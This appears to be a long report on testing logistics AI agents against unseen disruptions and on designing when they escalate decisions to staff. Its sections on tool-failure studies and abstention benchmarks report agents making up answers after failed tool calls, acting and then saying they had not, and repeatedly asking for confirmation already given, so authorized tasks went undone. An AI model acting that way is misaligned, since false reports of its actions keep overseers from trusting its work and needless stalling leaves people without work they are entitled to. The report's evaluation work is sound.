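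The benefit is smaller when all the callers want the same thing. If 1,000 rolled containers need places on the next ship and it has only 200, faster requests change which containers get on but not how many.

project44's agent finds out which containers missed their ship and what sailings are available, and an analyst decides what to do. The *STOCKTAKE* simulation gives some support for this division of work, since its agents usually recognised disruptions within a week but often ordered badly afterwards.

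Companies could test these explanations by publishing error rates for similar shipments in calm and disrupted weeks, including cases that agents passed to people. C.H. Robinson may already have suitable data, because its truckload comparison covers the October 2024 port strike and the 2025 tariff changes.

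## How to test an agent on exceptions it has not seen

Companies that run logistics agents have published almost nothing on how the agents perform in disrupted weeks, so a forwarder has to run its own tests. It can test the agent on past events that were held back from it, simulate new events, insert errors into correct bookings, or have the agent shadow staff on live shipments. All of these methods can make an agent look better than it is.

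### Holding out whole events

To test an arrival model on port strikes, a developer can tune it on every recorded strike except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each strike has been used as the test. In each round, all the shipments that a strike delayed go into either the tuning data or the test data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to choosing test data, recommends deciding what will be new when the model is in use and splitting the data accordingly. A forwarder preparing for the next strike would split the data by strike, because the model will face a strike it has not seen.

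Splitting records by date does not guarantee that the test exceptions are new to the agent. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) explains the problem for wildfires. Because a fire can burn for months, a split by date can put its early days in the training data and its later days in the test data. A forwarder that split its records at October 2, 2024, would divide the US port strike in the same way.

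The best evidence on how much this matters comes from disaster research. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted power cuts on the US East Coast from weather data. Their models did well on random splits of the data, but when the researchers held out whole events or states, accuracy fell substantially and the models often failed to beat a simple baseline.

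The gap was even clearer in a 2026 competition on mapping damaged buildings from satellite images, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Teams trained their models on images from 14 disasters. The organisers first ranked them on other images from the same disasters, then on images from a wildfire and a hurricane that were absent from the training data. The leader in the first round scored 0.513 out of 1, but 0.069 on the new disasters. The eventual winner scored 0.182 on the new disasters.

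Some of that drop may be because the two new disasters were harder to map. But the ranking also changed, with a correlation of only 0.35 between the two rounds (1 would mean the same order). A forwarder that picks the agent with the best score on familiar strikes could pick a poor one for the next strike.

The remaining data can still leak information about an event after the developer holds that event out of training. The early orders before the October 2024 strike and the backlog after it reflect the strike, so the developer has to remove those months as well. If the training data include later strikes, the model also gets information that nobody had at the time.

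For a language-model agent, the developer has to hold out more than shipment data. If staff rewrote the company's standard operating procedure after the strike, the new version contains what they learned, so a fair test would use the version on file on September 30, 2024.

### When the model already knows how the strike ended

Outcomes can also leak into the test through a language model's training data, which a forwarder cannot fix by cleaning its own files. The training data of a model trained after October 2024 may include the fact that the strike ended after three days. If the model then advises waiting instead of paying for a diversion, its advice may be based on that outcome. This problem affects many recent models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) lists training cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus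 4.7.

Even a faint memory can improve a score a great deal. Suppose an agent without any leaked knowledge would give a 20% chance that the strike ends within three days. The strike does end, so the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls to 0.16. Half the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error. In Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage, the general formula is:

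reduction in error = b · w(2 − w)

Here b is the squared error without the leak, and w is how far, on a scale from 0 to 1, the leak moves the forecast towards the outcome. Because b is largest for surprising outcomes, leakage inflates scores most on the exceptions a forwarder most wants to test.

Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes of the events. The copy that had seen the outcomes made better forecasts, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question. With 64 documents per question, the reduction in squared error was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth.

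Developers often look for leakage by comparing scores on events before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model also legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still showed the pattern that developers take for leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a back-test is free of leakage either.

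Leakage does not spoil every back-test. Five models showed no significant leakage when compared with a matched control model, although the method could have missed small effects. In a separate test, however, GPT-5.5's scores showed a jump at its training cutoff.

The simplest remedy is to use events from after the model's training cutoff. For GPT-5.5, these include the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 and the forced-labour duties that began in July. Leaving a margin of several months is safer, because the stated cutoff may be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites a model that correctly identified who was US president in 1936, though its training text supposedly ended in 1930.

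An agent that can search the web also needs time-stamped information, so that it sees only what was available when it makes the decision. The 50% duty on Canadian goods makes a good test case. On August 19, 2026, an agent should find the previous day's suspension of the duty but no sign that it would take effect on August 22. The test must exclude pages edited after August 19, even if they carry an earlier date.

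Researchers can test on older events by using models that never saw later text. The twelve *DatedGPT* (2026) models have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but with only 1.3 billion parameters each, they are far too small to show how a current booking agent would have handled the strike. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) present the accuracy of their own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound.

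A test can also use invented ports and dates. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of agents in finance, describes tests that hide asset names and dates. A forwarder could rename New York and move the strike to another year. But a model might still recognise a strike by 45,000 dockworkers at 14 ports, so those figures would have to change too. Hiding the names also removes useful information, such as which ports are close together, so the test has to supply it in another form. Fully simulated histories like those in *STOCKTAKE* avoid the risk of recognition, because no training text can contain them.

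### Simulated shocks that the instructions leave out

The instructions in STOCKTAKE describe every kind of disruption in advance. A developer could run the same simulated weeks twice, once with the passage on canal closures and once without it. If the agent notices closures later or spends more without the passage, the difference shows how much it depends on the warning.

A language model's training text probably covers several canal closures, so leaving out the passage does not make them new to the model. The developer should also invent rules with no obvious precedent. For example, a terminal might admit a truck only on days that match the last digit of its container's number.

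In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on kinds of change they had kept out of training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up places and do calculations with tools. Some copies learned from examples of correct runs and others by reinforcement learning. In the tests, the researchers renamed tools, reversed the order in which the agent had to use them, or made a necessary tool fail permanently.

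When a tool failure made the task impossible, the original model refused to answer 12.2% of the time. After training on correct runs, it refused at most 0.3% of the time and usually answered without mentioning the error. Copies trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged that the tool had failed but made up an answer anyway.

Lv and colleagues raised the agent's refusals of impossible tasks to at least 97.8% by adding altered runs to its training examples, including some with fatal errors. But the agent had then already trained on fatal errors, so they were no longer unfamiliar. When the researchers added only recoverable errors, it refused just 1.7% of the impossible tasks. Training on one kind of exception may therefore do little to prepare an agent for another, though larger models may apply more of what they learn to new kinds.

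A simulation should also cover the period before the shock. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents manage a simulated company's money for 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when business conditions worsened. The human baseline built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, while most agents stayed near the $15 million they started with. A freight test that begins on the first day of a strike would miss this weakness, because the agent would have no chance to plan around the date the dockworkers' contract expires.

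Conditions should also change partway through a case. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on a grid puzzle in which hazards can spread and the rules can change during play. The models did clearly worse than under fixed conditions. The freight equivalent is a port that closes after the agent has booked a container through it.

The designers of a simulation still have to guess how carriers and ports will respond. They can vary the guesses they are least sure of, such as whether a port takes six days or three weeks to recover. If a different agent performs best each time, they cannot use the simulation to decide which one to use.

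### Planting errors in sound bookings

To test an agent on booking errors, a developer can take bookings that staff have carefully checked, change one or more fields, and keep the originals as the correct answers. The changes should resemble real mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong port in the right city. Some should appear in only one document and others in all of them. The developer should also withhold a few types of error from the people who write the agent's rules.

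The test should include correct bookings to measure false alarms, and some of them should look unusual. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks such as scheduling and travel, changes date formats, replaces words with synonyms and adds distracting details. An agent that flags a booking because somebody wrote "3 Oct" instead of "October 3" would waste staff time.

The share of faulty bookings in the test can badly distort the results. Suppose an agent catches 90% of faulty bookings and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If half the bookings are faulty, about 98% of its flags will be correct, but if only 1% are faulty, that figure falls to about 31%.

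| | Test with half the bookings faulty | Live use with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty bookings caught | 4,500 | 90 |
| Sound bookings flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 31% |

If more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, staff may stop reading them carefully. The developer should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then recalculate the last row for the error rate the company expects.

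Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. If the developer changes the weight but leaves a price based on the old weight, the agent gets a clue that a real mistake might not provide. And if every tenth booking contains a glaring error, the agent may check more carefully than it would on an ordinary day.

### Shadow mode at Uber Freight

In shadow mode, an agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while staff or older software make the real decisions. Val Marchevsky, chief technology officer of Uber Freight, described his company's version at a 2026 conference. According to FreightWaves, newer models run alongside the existing system "without acting on live data". For instance, a truck-routing model proposes routes, and the company compares them with the old software's. Marchevsky also said general benchmarks predict performance poorly, so Uber Freight built its own.

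Neither FreightWaves nor *Moving from hype to ROI*, Uber Freight's summary of the same talk, gives results from a shadow test. The summary says the models run on "non-live data". If that means stored records, the test is closer to a back-test and has the same leakage problem. Live cases avoid this problem because the agent cannot have memorised outcomes that are not yet known.

Shadow mode cannot show how other companies would have reacted to the agent's choices. For example, when a carrier rolls a container, staff might wait for the next sailing when the agent would have moved the container to a second carrier. The forwarder then never learns whether the second carrier would have accepted it, refused it or charged double.

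Shadow mode also leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions, so its mistakes have no chance to build up. On the second day, the agent sees the situation that staff created by waiting and never has to deal with the results of its own first decision. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), distribution shift is especially difficult for agents because their actions can change their environment, which then affects them in turn.

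Scoring the agent by how often it agrees with staff can hide poor handling of exceptions, because most shipments are ordinary. Staff may be wrong when they disagree with the agent, so someone has to review each disagreement. A few months of shadow mode may also include no strikes.

A forwarder can fill part of the gap by asking the second carrier for a price and a sailing date without booking. It can then let the agent act on a few low-value shipments, with a person approving each step. Neither test shows what would happen if many forwarders' agents approached the same carrier during a strike.

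### Why 500 shipments may count as two

Shipments delayed by the same strike are not independent evidence, because they share its length and settlement. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For n shipments from a single strike it is:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of two shipments in the same strike. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups (here, strikes). Each shipment counts as a separate case if r is 0, and all the shipments in a strike count as one case if r is 1.

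With 500 shipments and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 500 / 250.5, or about 2. When the shipments are split equally among several strikes, the number of shipments per strike replaces n in the denominator.

| Shipments | Strikes | Correlation | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.9 |

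Using ten times as many shipments from the same strike barely increases the effective sample, whereas spreading the original 500 over five strikes increases it about fivefold. Estimating r requires comparing strikes, so a forwarder with data on only one has to assume a value or pool its records with other companies.

The number of independent cases also limits what a perfect score can prove. If an agent fails at rate f, its chance of getting all n independent cases right is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 trials without failure and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without failure.

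Treating the 500 shipments as independent would give a limit of 0.6%. With an effective sample of 2, the limit is about 78%. The second figure is rough because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns, putting an effective sample size into such a formula is an approximation. Both limits apply only to further cases of the same kind, so neither covers a strike unlike those in the test.

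### A test plan for a booking agent

A forwarder that wants an agent to enter bookings and handle the exceptions that follow can test it on cases from a different source for each type of exception. Before testing, the forwarder can decide what counts as noticing the problem and acting well.

| Exception | Source of cases | Noticing | Acting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight, port or consignee | Errors planted in checked bookings | Names the field and the document it conflicts with | Corrects it if the letter of instruction settles the matter, otherwise asks |
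| Rolled container | Shadow mode, then a small live trial | Finds the cause | Rebooks or fixes the papers, depending on the cause |
| Tariff change | Changes after the training cutoff, with dated notices | Cites the notice in effect | Quotes the right duty for the goods and loading date |
| Port closure | Held-out strikes and simulations | Recognises that the port is closed | Picks an open port that the cargo can still reach |
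| Unfamiliar disruption | Simulated shocks missing from the instructions | Reports what does not fit | Avoids costly commitments and asks a person |

The forwarder should run a simple rule on the same cases as the agent, such as one that copies the port from the letter, compares weights across documents and books the next sailing with space. If the agent can't beat the rule, there is little reason to pay for it. Staff should also handle the cases, with the same documents and time limit, and reviewers should not know whose decisions they are grading. Staff who worked through a past strike will remember how it ended, so they need invented cases or strikes from lanes they did not handle.

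Running each test case several times shows how consistent an agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that models which could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. Suppose a booking agent is right 90% of the time. If it always fails on the same tenth of cases, it gets 90% of cases right in all five runs, and staff can take over the kinds of booking it gets wrong. If it fails at random, it gets only about 59% of cases right in all five runs, and staff cannot tell which bookings to check. Running 100 cases five times still tests the agent on only 100 different cases.

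Some runs should include failed tool calls and reworded instructions. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), making up to 60% of tool calls fail only slightly reduced three models' chances of succeeding at least once in three tries, but greatly reduced their chances of succeeding all three times. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when 20% of calls failed, while their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. A booking agent should therefore be tested with the same letter of instruction in several wordings.

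The forwarder should report both the average cost per booking and the cost of the worst cases. Suppose an agent costs $5 on each of 995 bookings and $4,000 on each of five others. Its average is about $25 per booking, less than the $30 for staff, but a customer who suffers one of the $4,000 mistakes may leave. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep their safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare but severe harm.

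**Noticing and acting.** The forwarder should score these separately, as STOCKTAKE does. An agent might produce these results on 100 planted errors:

| | Acted well | Acted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 60 | 25 |
| Missed the error | 5 | 10 |

The agent noticed 85 errors and acted well on 65 bookings. It noticed but mishandled 25 errors, and reducing that number calls for better rules on what to do next, not better error detection. In five cases, the agent acted well without noticing the error. These would look like successes in a test that checked only the final booking, so reviewers also need the record of the agent's steps.

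The forwarder should report results separately for each exception in the plan, because in a combined score, thousands of easy weight errors could hide a complete failure on port closures. New customers may need separate results too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models and tested them on requests from later periods and other users. Performance fell, particularly on requests from other user groups or regions.

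*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before the runs and not combining the measures into one score. Otherwise, a forwarder that likes the agent may decide afterwards that the agent's weakest result matters least. Because there have been only a few independent port closures, perhaps no test result would justify letting the agent handle them alone.

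The forwarder should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. It also needs some cases that the agent's developers have never seen, because a case no longer tests an unseen exception once they have fixed the agent's mistakes on it.

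## When an agent should stop and ask a person

A forwarder may never be able to test an agent on enough port closures to trust it to handle them alone, so the forwarder has to decide which cases the agent should pass to staff. If the agent passes on too few, its errors reach customers, but if it passes on too many, staff fall behind and containers miss their sailings while they wait for a decision.

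### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

An agent should act alone only if the expected cost of its error is lower than the cost of asking a person:

act if p · C < k

An agent should ask a person when pC > k, where p is the probability that the agent is wrong, C is what the error would cost, and k is the cost of asking. If a wrong booking costs $2,000 and a $20 review would prevent it, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1%. If the review takes a day and the delay costs another $150, asking costs $170 and the threshold rises to 8.5%.

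The cost of waiting can change whether an agent should ask a person about most of a forwarder's shipments. In the earlier example, a model was right on 98% of ordinary shipments and 50% of exceptions, so the expected cost of its errors was $40 per ordinary shipment and $1,000 per exception. Staff should review every ordinary shipment if they can do it immediately, at a cost of $20 each, but none if each review takes a day, which raises the cost to $170. The agent should ask about exceptions in either case.

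If staff would correct only 80% of the agent's errors, reviewing an error prevents $1,600 of loss on average instead of $2,000, and the threshold for asking a person rises from 8.5% to about 10.6%.

The more an error costs, the lower the threshold and the harder it is to show that an agent meets it. If an error with dangerous goods costs $100,000, the agent may act alone only when its chance of error is below 0.17%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,760 independent cases without an error. Few forwarders have that many, so having a person approve all such bookings is more practical.

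The rule also requires a current value of p, which is hard to get after a distribution shift. Suppose an agent's record shows a 5% error rate on quotes for a certain product, and a new tariff raises the true rate to 20%. At 5% the expected loss is $100, so the agent acts without asking. The true expected loss is $400, which is $230 more than asking would have cost. An estimate of 12% would still have been much too low, but the agent would have asked because 12% is above the threshold. However, the agent's estimate may not change at all, since the booking looks the same as last month's.

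### How error changes with the answer rate

The answer rate is the share of cases that an agent decides without escalating them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Designing for Doubt* that researchers working on single predictions have long accepted declining to answer as legitimate, because a model that declines its low-confidence cases can be more accurate on the rest.

A graph can show this, with the answer rate on the horizontal axis and the error rate on answered cases on the vertical axis. If the agent's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the agent answers fewer cases. The table applies this to the port strike from the earlier example, when exceptions make up 30% of shipments.

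| Answer rate | Error if the agent escalates exceptions first | Error if it escalates at random | Error if it escalates ordinary shipments first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 85% | 10.5% | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 30.8% |

In the first case, escalating 30% of shipments removes most of the errors, and escalating more gains nothing. In the second, staff do more work but the agent's remaining decisions are no better. The third can arise after a tariff change, when the agent may be confident about a familiar product because it has thousands of old quotes for it, but unsure about a new customer's simple booking.

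A curve drawn from calm weeks is of little use in a strike, because the agent's confidence may no longer distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A forwarder should therefore also draw the curve for the events it held out of training.

### Ways to choose which cases to escalate

The simplest design gives every decision a confidence score and sends decisions that score below a threshold to a person. The score can come from the model's own estimate or from agreement among several attempts. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to score facts about supply chains, such as which firms refine the Australian lithium in Tesla's products. An agent runs between one and ten web searches on a question, and a language model rates how much the results disagree, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for contradiction. When a later round of searches supports the same fact, the system multiplies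 the two ratings, so two rounds at 0.3 leave an uncertainty of 0.09. *Helicase* suggests that a manager could act on the facts with low uncertainty and send the others to an analyst.

On the 20 hardest test questions, the system's average confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 25 percentage points. If that gap came from overconfidence, a stated 5% chance of error would mean an actual chance of about 30%, far above the 8.5% threshold. The multiplication also assumes that the searches are independent. Suppose one false report that a strike has ended appears on three trade sites. Three rounds of searches at 0.3 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.027, even though there is only one source. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their system can give high confidence to a repeated false claim.

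A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a case lies from past cases, regardless of the agent's confidence. If containers at a port have waited between one and four days, a wait of eight days triggers an escalation. The detector can also flag unusual combinations, such as a weight of 0.8 tonnes, which is common in general, for a furniture maker whose containers have always held seven to nine tonnes.

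Such a detector suits cases that the past data doesn't cover. It can miss concept shift, because the booking itself may look normal. It also flags harmless new cases, such as a customer's first shipment to a new port. If a forwarder sets the detector to flag the most unusual 1% of ordinary cases, staff will have to review 100 of every 10,000 shipments even when nothing is wrong.

Learned deferral compares the agent with the people who would take over. A developer trains a second model on past cases that both the agent and the staff decided, so that it can predict how likely each is to be wrong on a new case. Suppose it predicts a 10% error rate for the agent and 8% for the staff. If an error costs $2,000, asking would save an average of $40 but cost $170, so the agent should go ahead despite its error rate. This avoids sending people cases on which they would do little or no better. However,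 the second model also learns from past conditions. It may have learned that staff handle rolled containers well, but during a strike they have ten times as many and less time for each.

A forwarder can set fixed limits without estimating the agent's error rate. It can require approval above a certain price, for certain cargo or for any action that can't be undone, as some companies already do. The forwarder can write these limits into the agent's instructions or put them in separate software that checks each action before it happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two approaches with seven models in 144 simulated situations from personnel work and computer operations. The agent was supposed to pause in most of them because it lacked a necessary detail, confirmation or authorization, and to go ahead in 24 matched situations where it had what it needed.

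The separate software checks first for missing fields, then for an unconfirmed state, and finally for authorization. A second language model does the authorization check. Each cell in the table gives the share of hazardous situations in which the system stopped the action, followed by the share of authorized tasks it completed.

| Model | No instruction to pause | Written instruction | Enforced checks |
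|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorized tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With enforced checks, it completed 22. Llama, which had the fewest refusals to begin with, completed fewer authorized tasks with the checks than without them. Because there were only 24 such tasks, GPT-4o's 22 successes are compatible with a true completion rate from about 73% to 99%.

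With enforced checks, staff can also see which condition the agent failed to meet, which shortens a review. The checks would still allow the West Port booking in the earlier example, since every field is filled in and the customer did authorize a booking.

An event trigger withdraws an agent's authority when a tariff or strike is announced. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance model with a similar rule for software that restocks supermarkets. Before each important action, the agent has to read the relevant rules and decide whether to proceed, correct its plan or escalate. It may normally replace one approved supplier with another, but during a supplier disruption a person has to review every replacement, whatever the order is worth.

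In April 2026 the researchers reported ten runs of the disruption scenario, each worded differently. The agent escalated correctly in all ten, and across four scenarios it made 38 correct decisions out of 40. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small and covered only one workflow. Ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% even if the runs were independent, and ten wordings of one scenario are weaker evidence than ten different disruptions would be. The system also told the agent that a disruption was under way, so the test shows that the agent followed the rule once it had this information but did not measure whether it could recognise a disruption itself.

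One of the two errors concerned a $45,000 purchase order, above the $10,000 limit for orders without approval. The agent retrieved the right rules but still reached the wrong conclusion. Ordinary code that compares the two numbers would not make this mistake, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding such code where a company needs certainty. Their rules also require a person to confirm every irreversible action, including any purchase order. Read literally, this requirement sends every order to staff, which makes the $10,000 limit redundant.

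A forwarder has to decide what starts each trigger, which shipments it covers and when it ends. A tariff trigger can start with the official notice, cover the listed products and origins, and end once staff have updated the rates and checked a sample of new quotes. A strike trigger should start before the dockworkers' contract expires, because containers loaded weeks earlier will arrive after that date. It should stay on until the backlog clears.

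| Design | New tariff | Port strike | Booking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | May miss it, because the booking looks familiar | Works if confidence falls on affected shipments | Works if the agent notices conflicting documents |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | May miss it for the same reason | Catches unusual waits and queues | Catches odd values, but not a plausible wrong port |
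| Learned deferral | Relies on error rates from before the tariff | Relies on staff having their usual time | Works for errors that staff have often corrected |
| Fixed limits | Catch large or risky shipments only | Catch costly diversions only | Catch large or risky shipments only |
| Event trigger | Catches it if the product list is right | Catches it if someone sets the dates well | Misses it, because nobody announces an error |

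No single row covers all three events. Event triggers and document checks work well together because announcements reveal tariffs and port strikes that a booking cannot show, while comparing documents can catch booking errors without an announcement.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past forecasting errors to set ranges that should contain the true outcome a chosen percentage of the time. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the basic method and a version that adapts as conditions change.

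Suppose a forwarder wants ranges that miss no more than 10% of the time. It takes 99 past arrival forecasts that it did not use to fit the model and sorts their errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2.5 days, each new forecast gets a range of 2.5 days on either side. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

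An agent can use the forecast range to decide when to ask a person. If the forecast is day 30, with a range of 27.5 to 32.5, and the customer needs the goods by day 35, the agent can carry on because the whole range falls before the deadline. If the customer needs them by day 31, the goods could arrive on time or late, so the agent should ask.

The calculation works for any forecasting model, however poor, but it assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. A strike breaks this assumption because the largest errors all come at the end.

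Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all shipments. If exceptions make up 2% of shipments, the ranges could contain the true arrival 91.6% of the time for ordinary shipments but only 10% of the time for exceptions. When a strike raises exceptions to 30% of shipments, the overall rate would fall to about 67%. Reweighting the old errors can correct for this only if the mix of shipments is all that has changed.

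The adaptive version by Gibbs and Candès changes the range after each outcome. It keeps a level α, which starts at the target miss rate, and updates it as follows:

new α = old α + γ · (target − miss)

The miss term is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the range, and each success raises it by 0.005, which narrows the range.

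| Latest outcome | Level | Error that sets the next range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 90th of 99 |
| First miss | 0.055 | 94th of 99 |
| Second miss | 0.01 | Largest of 99 |
| Third miss | −0.035 | None, the range is unbounded |

After three straight misses, the forecast range becomes unbounded, meaning the container could arrive at any time, so an agent that relies on the forecast must abstain. An unbounded range cannot miss, so each outcome raises the level again. The range becomes finite after eight outcomes, and if none of the next 19 is a miss, the level returns to 0.10.

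A smaller step gives steadier ranges but reacts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With that step, it would take 23 straight misses to get below zero. They show that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however conditions change. With a step of 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 outcomes must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, but with a step of 0.005 it could be 18 points away.

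A method can be accurate on average over 1,000 shipments and still do badly during a three-day strike. It could also meet the target by giving nine of every ten shipments an unlimited range and the tenth a range that is far too narrow. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them, including through the 2008 financial crisis. But an investor learns each day's volatility by the next day, while a logistics agent may wait much longer to learn when a shipment arrives.

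### Outcomes that arrive weeks late

A forwarder that ships ten containers a day on a six-week voyage will make 420 forecasts with the old range after a change before it learns the first outcome.

The correction can also go too far. Suppose the 30 containers due during a three-day strike all miss their ranges. If the forwarder learned each outcome immediately, the third miss would make the range unbounded and prevent the other 27. When outcomes arrive late, the forwarder makes all 30 forecasts before it learns of any miss, so the level falls from 0.10 to −1.25. At ten successes a day, the level then takes 25 days to climb back to zero. Until it does, the agent abstains on every forecast for that lane, perhaps long after the port has recovered. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows for late outcomes, and parts of its error bound grow in proportion to the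 longest delay for a similar reason.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delayed results by splitting the cases among several copies of its method, so that each copy receives the result of one forecast before it makes the next. A forwarder that makes one forecast a day and waits six weeks for each result would need 42 copies. Each copy would get a new case every six weeks, so it would take 18 weeks to register three misses in a row.

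*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that a related guarantee still holds when outcomes are reported late, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Freight arrival forecasts don't meet that condition, because lateness is the outcome being forecast. On-time arrivals are recorded first, so the early results after a disruption look better than the full set will.

A forwarder can reduce this bias by recording a miss when the last day of the range passes rather than when the container arrives. It can also forecast each stage of the journey separately. The forwarder will know within days whether the container left Shanghai on its planned ship, and will know whether it made its connection at Singapore well before it reaches Rotterdam.

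### Tests of abstention in language models

Prediction ranges suit an agent that acts on a forecast, but a language-model agent that enters bookings also has to recognise when a detail is missing or two documents disagree. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models recognise questions they cannot answer, using over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one example, somebody asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. Other questions concern facts that changed after the model's training, as a tariff rate might.

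Larger models in the same family were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models contain internal signs that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't mention it. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

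Newer tests let the agent act. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks they built in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other task is identical except for one change that should make the agent stop, such as a file dated 2024 that an official register lists as 2025. An agent passes only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

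| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, have almost the same combined score, but a forwarder would see Gemini carry out more faulty instructions and Claude get stuck on more good ones.

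Agents did worst when sources contradicted each other, as they often do after a booking error. On average, agents passed 28% of those pairs, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent saw the sign and carried on. This is a good reason to have ordinary code compare the documents and block the booking if they differ.

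The agents also abstained about as often on tasks that only required a report as on tasks that changed records or sent money, where errors are harder to undo. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent that cancels a container's booking before confirming a replacement could leave the cargo without a ship.

When an agent should have abstained, it did so properly about 60% of the time. In 20% of runs it went ahead, and in 18% it stopped without telling anyone why. In the remaining 2.6%, it took the action and then said it hadn't. A forwarder can catch silent stops with an alarm for any case that has neither an outcome nor an escalation after a set time. The forwarder has to compare the agent's message with the log of its actions to catch false claims.

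Successive Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively, on the tasks that called for abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. The tests ran each task once and date from the first half of 2026, so later models may do better. A forwarder that upgrades its model still needs to retest both acting and abstaining.

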